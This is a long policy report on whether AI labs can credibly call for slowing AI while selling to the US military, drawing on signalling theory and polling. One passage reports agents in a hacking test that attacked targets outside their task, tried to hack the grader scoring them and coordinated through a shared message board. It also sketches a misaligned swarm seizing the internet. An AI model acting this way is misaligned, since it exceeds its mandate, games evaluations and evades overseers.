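# Can a frontier AI lab credibly call for slowing AI while competing for national security work?

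## What are the labs asking for, and what do they sell to national security agencies?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems want AI to advance more slowly, but they also supply AI to the US military. The clearest case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Four days earlier, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), an investigation by the news site The Intercept, reported that Anthropic and three competitors had signed agreements in July 2025 to build AI prototypes for the Department of Defense, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

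The competitors were OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Leaders of all three endorsed Amodei's essay the day it appeared. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic because it has the longest public record on both slowing AI and national security work, but the question applies to all four companies.

A lab can think, without obvious contradiction, that AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up and that a democracy's armed forces should have good AI. But military customers want more capable systems, and want them before an adversary has them. A company that sells to those customers while asking their government to hold the technology back gives people reason to question how serious the request is.

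People in this debate use some terms loosely, so this report defines them here. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training of more capable models. National security work means supplying models or services to defence, intelligence or nuclear agencies, for tasks ranging from sorting documents to choosing targets. A company has a dual role if it supplies a military capability and also argues for limits on it.

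Pacing is hard to define precisely. Amodei's phrase is building AI "at a balanced rate", which specifies neither a capability level nor a date. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more precisely, as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. Both the time and the capability level could be measured.

### The September 2026 essay

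Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. He says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have become good at helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. As models improve, they do more of the research and speed it up, which leaves the people responsible for understanding and controlling each model less time to do so.

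The other reason is an accident at OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of hacking ability. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August 2026. In Amodei's account, the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to the task without being asked, sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months trained models that shared what amounted to a message board, and that this became known only after the break-in.

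Nobody got hurt and the economic damage was small, so Amodei's argument relies on a hypothetical. Within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same misalignment (the gap between what a system does and what its developers want) might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei calls this "my worry", which is a fair label, since the essay's only support for the 6 to 12 months is that capabilities are improving quickly. The observation that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, is better supported and makes it harder to dismiss the episode as one company's sloppiness.

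In the essay, Amodei also explains why he didn't want this in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, called for a pause. He thinks a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. Models now misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

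The plan has three steps, and they bind Anthropic very unevenly.

Anthropic took on embedded evaluators immediately and unilaterally. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside a lab, who checks whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, observes that no lab had previously committed itself to unilateral measures without coordination, but also that the measures are modest. Both observations seem right. Embedded evaluators don't slow a training run, but they can make it possible to check a later promise to slow down, which is the purpose Amodei's essay gives this step.

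Under the plan, AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate the slowdown by agreeing on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is understandable, because an agreement among the leading companies to slow down together would also ease the competition between them.

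The last step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", which in practice mostly means coordination with China. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) recounts in *The Race to What?*. If democracies slow down by more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which in Amodei's words would put them "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

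These requests are connected, because the lead over China determines how much AI development can slow, and export controls are a way to extend that lead. This is a form of conditional restraint, an offer to slow down if competitors are bound to do the same, with some room to move first while the lead lasts. It also makes a military argument part of the case for slowing down. Bauschard objects that the essay asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than it demonstrates it, and never settles what a lead is in, though model benchmarks, cyber offence, robotics and factory output could each have a different leader. This objection seriously weakens the plan, because nobody can work out how much slowing the lead permits without knowing how large it is.

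Amodei writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He also promises that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". So he is asking for a slowdown in which no participant loses ground to another, which makes it easier to agree to and less of a sacrifice.

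### How the position changed during 2026

In January 2026 Amodei already described AI as an existential risk. But Puel recalls that Amodei thought at the time that slowing or stopping development was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for substantial regulation but not a slowdown. It based its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test any AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the model posed unacceptable risks. Amodei acknowledged that AI might come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aeroplanes, perhaps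 fairly soon, and that harsher measures might then make sense, but advised against adopting them prematurely.

In the same public essay, a few pages after the section on safety testing, Anthropic's chief executive also favours arming democracies with AI. Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic strength for any nation, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Amodei argues that democracies should form a coalition that shares chips internally, denies them to adversaries, and ensures it has enough AI-powered drones, cyber defences and classified computing. Amodei also sees a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, against foreign adversaries, but wants rules that place them under the oversight of courts and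 senior officers, and would ban their use at home.

The premise about China was the same in September as in January, but it now limited the size of a slowdown instead of ruling one out. Anthropic had also been sceptical of acting alone. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays the company's earlier view that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The September essay is compatible with that view, since the step Anthropic took alone was to admit evaluators.

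In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that work with embedded evaluators had begun and sketched principles for legislation. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay describes the international step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the three export-control bills that Amodei backs: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. In December Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is in tension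 with calling a pause undesirable, but the practical difference is small as long as nobody can verify such a freeze.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI want

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered the September essay within hours. In a post that Grech (2026) quotes in *Dario Is Right*, he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised on embedded evaluators that "we will do the same". Altman also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, according to an Axios timeline that Mok (2026) reproduces in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. OpenAI had already endorsed a summer petition from 1,224 employees of frontier labs, as Mowshowitz records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the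 US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, which would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for one.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, called for a US-led standards body that would test "frontier-class" models for national security threats. TechNews' *監管前沿 AI 刻不容緩，Demis Hassabis 籲美國設立獨立標準機構* (2026) reports that he also wanted international regulators to act at once. In September he wrote that the details of Amodei's plan needed work but that "the direction is correct", and presented the standards body as part of the same effort.

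Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, told the *Financial Times* that capabilities must not run ahead of safety and that slower releases of frontier models, without a full pause in research, were worth considering, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). The same article describes an essay by DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who found a worrying decline in how transparent the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is and suggested that regulation could help where competition weakens a company's incentive to fix this.

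In October, Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that regulating something we don't yet fully understand would be a mistake, and that bad regulation does more harm than too little. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 程 (2026) presents this as general coolness towards the bills that governments are drafting. The remark can be reconciled with July, since a standards body can revise its tests far more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. But Google's position on binding limits is still unclear.

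Musk posted only "Dario is right" and named no measure that xAI would adopt. He had signed the 2023 letter that called for a pause, as Grech points out, but according to the Axios timeline in Mok, he had pointedly stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown.

### What the labs sell

National security work covers a wide range of uses. At the mild end, a model looks for weaknesses in the government's own networks or summarises documents that an analyst has no time to read. Planning, such as moving supplies or comparing courses of action, is closer to the fighting. In targeting, a model sifts imagery and intercepted messages and proposes what to strike. At the far end, software controls the weapon itself. Unlike a radar or a missile, a general-purpose language model can be useful at most points on this range, so the buyer doesn't need a new product to go from summarising reports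 to ranking targets. The contract, along with whatever the lab has trained the model to refuse, is largely what keeps it to the milder uses.

Anthropic entered this market early. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US military and intelligence agencies. The partners offered Claude to defence and intelligence agencies inside Palantir's secure systems, for work such as finding patterns in large datasets and reviewing documents, but did not announce a price.

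The July 2025 agreements with the four labs each have a ceiling of $200 million, so the Pentagon could spend at most $800 million in total, and possibly much less. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, including later amendments, through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The planned applications included "warfighting," automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. The prototypes became the basis for AI tools that the Department of Defense now runs across its classified networks, and one of the released contracts covers OpenAI's deployment on those networks.

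Public statements from 2025 had described the work in milder terms. Google spoke of helping the Pentagon to "scale the adoption of agentic AI across enterprise systems", which could also describe ordinary business software. The contracts involved much more than selling software. All four contain an "information sharing" provision under which the lab and the military exchange data, and Biddle concludes that the Pentagon expected the companies to help shape how its forces used the technology. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the terms had engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

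The government redacted many of the records heavily, which limits what they prove. A contract for prototypes shows what the parties agreed to build, but it is weaker evidence of how any soldier or analyst later used it. The records do rule out the possibility that the labs sold the Pentagon a chatbot and ignored how it would be used.

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon ended in a public dispute in early 2026. They disagreed over use limits, the contract terms in which a lab forbids certain uses of its model.

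### The four labs side by side

| Lab | What it asks for on pace | National security work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slower capability gains without a halt; embedded evaluators in every frontier lab; coordination among companies in democracies; talks with China alongside export controls | Claude offered through Palantir from November 2024; July 2025 Pentagon agreement, up to $200 million, before the break in 2026; Amodei argues for AI-powered drones and shared defence among democracies |
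| OpenAI | Agrees with pacing and has promised embedded evaluators; endorsed the employees' request for international work on tools for pacing | July 2025 Pentagon agreement, up to $200 million; a contract for deployment on classified networks |
| Google | Hassabis backs the direction of Amodei's plan and wants a US-led standards body to test frontier models, but warns against premature regulation | July 2025 Pentagon agreement, up to $200 million, which Google presents as wider use of AI agents across the department |
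| xAI | Musk's endorsement of Amodei's essay, with no measures attached | July 2025 Pentagon agreement, up to $200 million |

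## When should anyone believe a company that asks to be slowed down?

Leaders of all four labs have endorsed pacing, but they gave up very little by doing so. A lab that only wanted to look responsible, or hoped its rivals would slow down first, could make the same statement as a lab that meant it. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in job applicants, generals and political advisers, and much of what they found applies to AI labs.

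Here, a lab is "sincere" if it would accept a binding slowdown that applied to itself as well as to its rivals. A greedy lab can be sincere in this sense. An insincere lab asks for restraint but would try to escape any rule that constrained it.

### What talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without losing anything, whether or not the speaker means it. It can still carry information, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much. In the model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender can't credibly report the exact truth, only a range that contains it. Talk becomes more informative as their interests get closer.

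In a textbook version of the model, the danger from the next generation of AI models lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the lab knows where. The government wants the strictness of its rules to equal the danger. The lab wants them 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals more. If the government took the lab's figure at face value, the lab would inflate it. At most, the lab can credibly say whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The government then sets the rules at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A lab that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 would like rules at 0.4, halfway between those two responses, so it gains nothing by lying. If the lab wanted rules at least 0.25 stricter than the government did, the government could learn nothing from what the lab said.

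By this reasoning, Amodei's vague warning that the danger is high deserves more weight than his precise figure of 6 to 12 months.

It also matters which way the speaker leans. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker can have good reason to consult a biased adviser. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser can't. In an invented example, a general who likes weapons programmes approves 95% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones, so the general's approval is weak evidence that a programme is good. The general's rejection is stronger evidence that a programme is bad, because the general rejects 30% of the bad ones and only 5% of the good ones, a ratio of six to one. For a neutral analyst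 who is right four times out of five, the ratio is four to one.

If companies always want fewer rules, a company that asks for rules is more believable because it is going against its usual leaning. But people disagree about which way a frontier lab leans, as Hanley and Rao's suspicion of the antitrust request shows. So a call for pacing is more believable for this reason only in the parts that would hurt the company making it. Export controls on China do little harm to an American lab and hamper its foreign competitors. Permission to coordinate with rivals may well help it. A government power to block or reverse the lab's own releases, which Amodei supported in June, is the programme's best evidence of sincerity because it would hurt the lab.

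Calvert's result also implies that a defence ministry that wants more capable AI may reasonably pay more attention to a warning from one of its suppliers than to the same warning from a company that has always refused military contracts, because the supplier's warning is more surprising.

Governments can't simply ignore the labs as interested parties, because the labs know more about their own models than anyone else does. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an ally who knows less, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the ally, because hearing only the informed adviser keeps that adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser with the ally. A government facing a lab with that much bias would do better to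 rely on its own testers, even if they understood the models less well.

A claim can be credible whatever the speaker's motives if others can verify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older line of research on verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Silence is then informative, because a speaker with good news would have disclosed it. Embedded evaluators could bring some of a lab's claims closer to verifiable disclosure. For example, a chief executive's statement in an essay that "we took adequate time to test this model" is cheap talk unless an outsider has enough access to check it.

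### Costly signals

The usual remedy for cheap talk is to require the speaker to give something up. The economist Michael Spence explained in a 1973 paper on job markets why this sacrifice has to be greater for some speakers than for others. In his example, employers can't tell able workers, who are worth 2 to them, from less able workers, who are worth 1. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but a given amount of it takes the less able worker twice as much effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. Measured in the same units as wages, reaching 1.5 takes the able worker 0.75 of effort. That leaves 1.25, which is more than the 1 an unschooled worker gets. The less able worker would need 1.5 of effort and be left with 0.5, so he skips the schooling. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups. If schooling took both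 kinds of worker the same effort, they would make the same choice and employers still couldn't tell them apart.

A costly signal is an act that an insincere actor would be less willing to take than a sincere one, so expense alone isn't enough. A large safety team costs a lab a lot of money, but it also improves the product and attracts good researchers, so an insincere lab might fund one too. Giving up a contract, or accepting a rule that could delay the next model, is harder to explain as good business.

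Spence's idea reached international relations through Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, which distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. In the first, sinking costs, a leader bears a cost at once, whatever happens later, as when a state mobilises troops. In the second, tying hands, the leader faces a penalty later, and only if the promise turns out to be false. For example, a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down faces an angry public at home, which Fearon calls an audience cost. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s for American promises to defend distant allies.

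In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. But Fearon notes that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to hold in every real case, so costly signals are strong evidence but not proof.

Labs can both sink costs and tie their hands. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in early 2026, it mostly sank a cost, since the business was lost whatever the company did next. A promise to admit embedded evaluators ties a company's hands, at least loosely, because the evaluators could report a breach and employees, customers and journalists would then punish the company. A statute would tie them much more tightly. The risk that Fearon attaches to tied hands also applies here, because a lab that had bound itself to slow down would be stuck if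 a rival sped up. That is a respectable reason to offer conditional restraint, though such an offer also suits a lab that expects the condition to fail.

### Why a sincere lab still races

Labs that ask for a slowdown may mean it even though, as critics often point out, they are still building more capable models as fast as they can. A small game shows why. Two labs each choose whether to slow or to race. In each cell, the first number is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

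| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B slows, Lab A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Lab A does better by racing either way, and so does Lab B, so both race and get 1. Both would prefer an enforced slowdown, which would give each of them 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A lab in this position can honestly ask for a rule and race until the rule arrives, so racing alone doesn't show that the lab is insincere.

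The game also shows how large the rule's penalty for racing has to be. The payoff from racing is 1 higher than the payoff from slowing, whatever the other lab does, so if regulators catch every violation, any penalty above 1 makes both labs slow down. If they catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to exceed 4. A lab that admits outsiders who can detect cheating therefore lowers the penalty the rule needs.

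An insincere lab has different payoffs. Suppose Lab A is confident of winning and values a race at 3.5, where a sincere lab would value it at 1. Lab A prefers the race to an enforced slowdown, which is worth 3. It would still like Lab B to slow down alone, which is worth 4, so it has reason to praise restraint in public. Unlike a sincere lab, however, it will oppose an enforceable rule that constrains both labs. Such opposition is therefore evidence of insincerity in a way that racing isn't.

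A lab's position on a bill is limited evidence of its sincerity. A sincere lab might oppose a bill because it is badly drafted or binds only American companies, and Hassabis's warning in October about bad regulation could reflect either concern. An insincere lab can also support a bill that it expects to fail. The best evidence is how a lab behaves towards a rule that would work and has a real chance of passing. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that shortly before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI described its push for mandatory national safety requirements and its continued support for state legislation. That is the right kind of position, but lobbying records are a better test than public statements.

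The prisoner's dilemma may also be too pessimistic. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote for himself, argues that the risk of catastrophe can change each side's incentives. In his example, a country that builds superintelligent AI first faces a 50% chance of human extinction, and one whose competitor builds it first faces 60%. If the other side is rushing, it makes sense to rush too. But if neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%. A country that then rushed alone would add 40 percentage points to its own risk of extinction in exchange for a better position if it survived, and many would decline that trade. In the two-lab game, this is like cutting the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, so that a lab whose rival slows would rather slow too. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does.

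Promises are more credible in a stag hunt, because a lab that expects its rival to slow down has no reason to break its word. Carlsmith points out that if everyone assumes the others will defect, everyone will, and that cooperation becomes more likely the more credibly each side shows it is willing to cooperate. But a lab that intends to race still does better if its rival slows down (a payoff of 2 rather than 1), so it has some reason to make a false promise. Carlsmith also concedes that anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary will race regardless.

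Carlsmith also distinguishes between two kinds of restraint that a lab can exercise alone. A lab "burns a lead" when it slows down but is far enough ahead not to fall behind. If slowing down does put it behind, it has dropped out of the race. A lab gives up far more by dropping out, so that would be a much stronger signal. Amodei's proposal that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China is of the first kind. It may still be sincere, but outsiders learn less from it.

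### How much should a defence bid count?

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several pieces of evidence about a lab's sincerity. Belief can be expressed as odds, the probability that the lab is sincere divided by the probability that it isn't. Each new act multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability that a sincere lab would do it divided by the probability that an insincere lab would. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

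| What the lab does | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 50% |
| Calls for restraint | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Refuses something valuable on principle | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 90% |
| Bids for defence work | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | about 86% |

The call for restraint raises the probability that the lab is sincere only from 50% to 60%, because insincere labs make such calls too. The refusal raises the odds from 1.5 to 9, or 90%, because few insincere labs would make that sacrifice. The defence bid then cuts the odds by a third, from 9 to 6, which lowers the probability to about 86%.

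The bid does so little damage because, on these numbers, most sincere labs also bid. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Each row below starts from the 90% the lab had reached before it bid.

| Probability that a sincere lab bids | Probability that an insincere lab bids | Belief after the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | about 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% |
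| 0.9 | 0.6 | about 93% |

A bid for defence work should lower confidence in a lab's sincerity only to the extent that sincere labs bid less often than insincere ones. If both kinds bid equally often, perhaps because every large technology company sells to the government, the bid is irrelevant. If sincere labs bid more often, because they want influence over how armed forces use AI, the bid is evidence of sincerity. Anyone who thinks defence work discredits a call for restraint has to believe that a sincere lab would usually avoid such work. Most of the disagreement over labs doing both is about how likely a sincere lab is to bid, though hardly anyone puts it this way.

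The order of events doesn't change the result, but leaving one out does. The call for a slowdown multiplies the lab's odds by 1.5 and the bid multiplies them by two-thirds, so without the refusal the two cancel and belief returns to 50%. With these numbers, a lab that has only called for a slowdown and bid for national security work has given nobody a reason to trust it more than before.

But a lab can refuse the Pentagon's terms only if it has first sought the Pentagon's business. Suppose that 0.6 and 0.1 are the probabilities that a sincere and an insincere lab already doing defence work would refuse bad terms. A lab that calls for restraint, bids, and then refuses still has an 86% probability of being sincere, as before. A lab that calls for restraint and never bids also ends at 86%, since 40% of sincere labs stay away and only 10% of insincere ones do. A lab that bids and accepts whatever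 terms it gets falls to 31%. The two 86% figures match only because of the numbers chosen, but accepting bad terms must count against a lab's sincerity if refusing them is good evidence for it.

A reader's conclusion also depends on their starting point. Someone who initially gives the lab only a 20% chance of being sincere ends at 60% after the same call, refusal and bid, so two reasonable people can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree.

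### What experiments on hypocrisy have found

People don't multiply odds when they judge somebody who breaks their own advice. Psychologists have found in experiments that people's reactions depend on more than the inconsistency. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and three Yale colleagues proposed that people who condemn a bad act signal that they don't commit it themselves, and that a hypocrite offends because that signal is false.

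They ran five studies. In one, 619 people read about a runner taking performance-enhancing drugs, a student cheating on a take-home exam, an employee missing a deadline and a hiker having an affair. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the act, but only when they didn't know how the character behaved. Another study found that condemning an act made a character look better than flatly saying "I don't do that" did. When characters turned out to download music illegally, participants judged one who had condemned it more harshly than one who had lied about it.

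The most relevant result for the labs concerns "honest hypocrites," who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes commit it. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* reports that participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The admission had to correct the specific false impression, and admitting an unrelated fault didn't help.

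On this evidence, concealing defence work would hurt a lab more than doing it. Amodei argues publicly for arming democracies, so readers have little reason to feel deceived. Google's mild public description of its Pentagon agreement is closer to the false signal that participants in Jordan's study disliked.

Openness may carry its own penalty, however. A summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes 2023 research by Huppert and colleagues on people who take a nuanced moral stance about honesty. Hypocrisy was still penalised, but admitting to moral nuance was "even worse". Jordan's honest hypocrites called the act wrong and confessed to falling short. Amodei doesn't confess to any failing, and argues that supplying democratic armed forces and slowing down are both right. That looks more like a nuanced stance than an honest confession, and so does "we will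 slow down if the others do". Lying is simpler than AI policy, so the penalty may not carry over, but if it does, it would help explain why labs prefer to talk about safety and defence on separate occasions.

The best measurements of how inconsistency affects a policy argument come from climate research. In two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber described a climate researcher who advised an audience to use less energy, and varied what the audience learned about the researcher's own habits. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) reports that people minded a wasteful home more than frequent flying, and that buying carbon offsets helped but didn't fully make up for the researcher's energy use.

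Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, then tested whether damage to the adviser's credibility also reduces support for the policy. They recruited 3,646 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about a researcher who gave a talk recommending one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When an audience member asked a question, the researcher described living in either a modest home with low energy use or a large, wasteful one.

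On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the frugal researcher scored +0.51 on average and the wasteful one +0.07. The gap was similar in the 2016 surveys, at +0.55 against 0.00. Support for the policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the drop was 0.07 points and could have been due to chance. Inconsistency lowered credibility by 22% of the full scale and policy support by about 5%.

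The credibility figure probably overstates the harm. Two of the six statements behind it were that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with the advice and that the researcher has good reasons for the behaviour. A wasteful home lowers agreement with both almost by definition. The paper also reports that 69 of the 81 people who found the researcher most credible supported a carbon tax, while 26 of the 34 who found the researcher least credible opposed it. This may be because people who already like a carbon tax find its advocates more credible.

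In a separate study of 1,772 people, Attari and her co-authors tested whether an adviser can regain credibility. Some participants read that the researcher used to waste energy or fly constantly but had since cut back, partly or completely. Participants judged the researcher by current rather than past behaviour, and even partial reform restored credibility to roughly the level of a researcher with a small footprint.

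Parts of this don't transfer to companies. A researcher's home energy use has no measurable effect on the climate, whereas a frontier lab does a large part of the AI development it wants to slow, so inconsistency should matter more for a lab. On the other hand, the researcher was ignoring advice that anyone can follow alone, while a lab that asks for a rule binding everyone isn't breaking that rule before it exists. Defence work also doesn't directly contradict a call to slow AI, as faster training would. A lab that does defence work is more like a climate researcher who consults for an oil company than one who wastes energy at home, because people would suspect a conflict of interest. These experiments didn't test the effect of that suspicion.

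The audience differs too. The 2019 participants were more liberal than the country as a whole and were reading about an invented person. A lab has to convince legislators, officials and rival executives, who have their own interests and can read contracts. Attari and her co-authors cite research finding that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. They also didn't measure how long the loss of credibility lasts.

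### What the public thinks

Polls in 2026 show that Americans tend to support slowing AI, as the labs have asked, but that the people making the request are unpopular. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% wanted it faster. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). When asked to choose, 73% put safe development ahead of keeping the American lead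 and 23% chose the lead.

These answers show support for slowing down, but not whether people believe the companies that ask for it. The same Reuters/Ipsos poll gives some reason to doubt that they do, since 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

The closest thing to a direct measure of trust is a CNBC and Generation Lab survey from August, before the September essay. It asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than three in four didn't trust Amodei. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% distrusted Altman, 70% Musk and 81% Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at only 35%.

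So the executive with the most detailed record of asking for regulation, whose company had given up Pentagon business a few months earlier, did worse than Altman and Musk. Costly signals may still work, but only on people who notice them, and people who barely know a name may well choose "don't trust". Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* from May, which let people answer in their own words, supports that reading. Several respondents brought up Anthropic's stance on military and surveillance uses unprompted and approved of it, while Palantir and xAI drew the most negative comments.

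## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is the best candidate for a costly signal from any of the four labs. The company refused something much narrower than military work, and what the refusal signalled depends on that scope.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits that followed Anthropic's refusal, laid out the background in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic let these customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, run offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection, but it forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.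 Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger then. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, its security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

### Why "all lawful uses" was the sticking point

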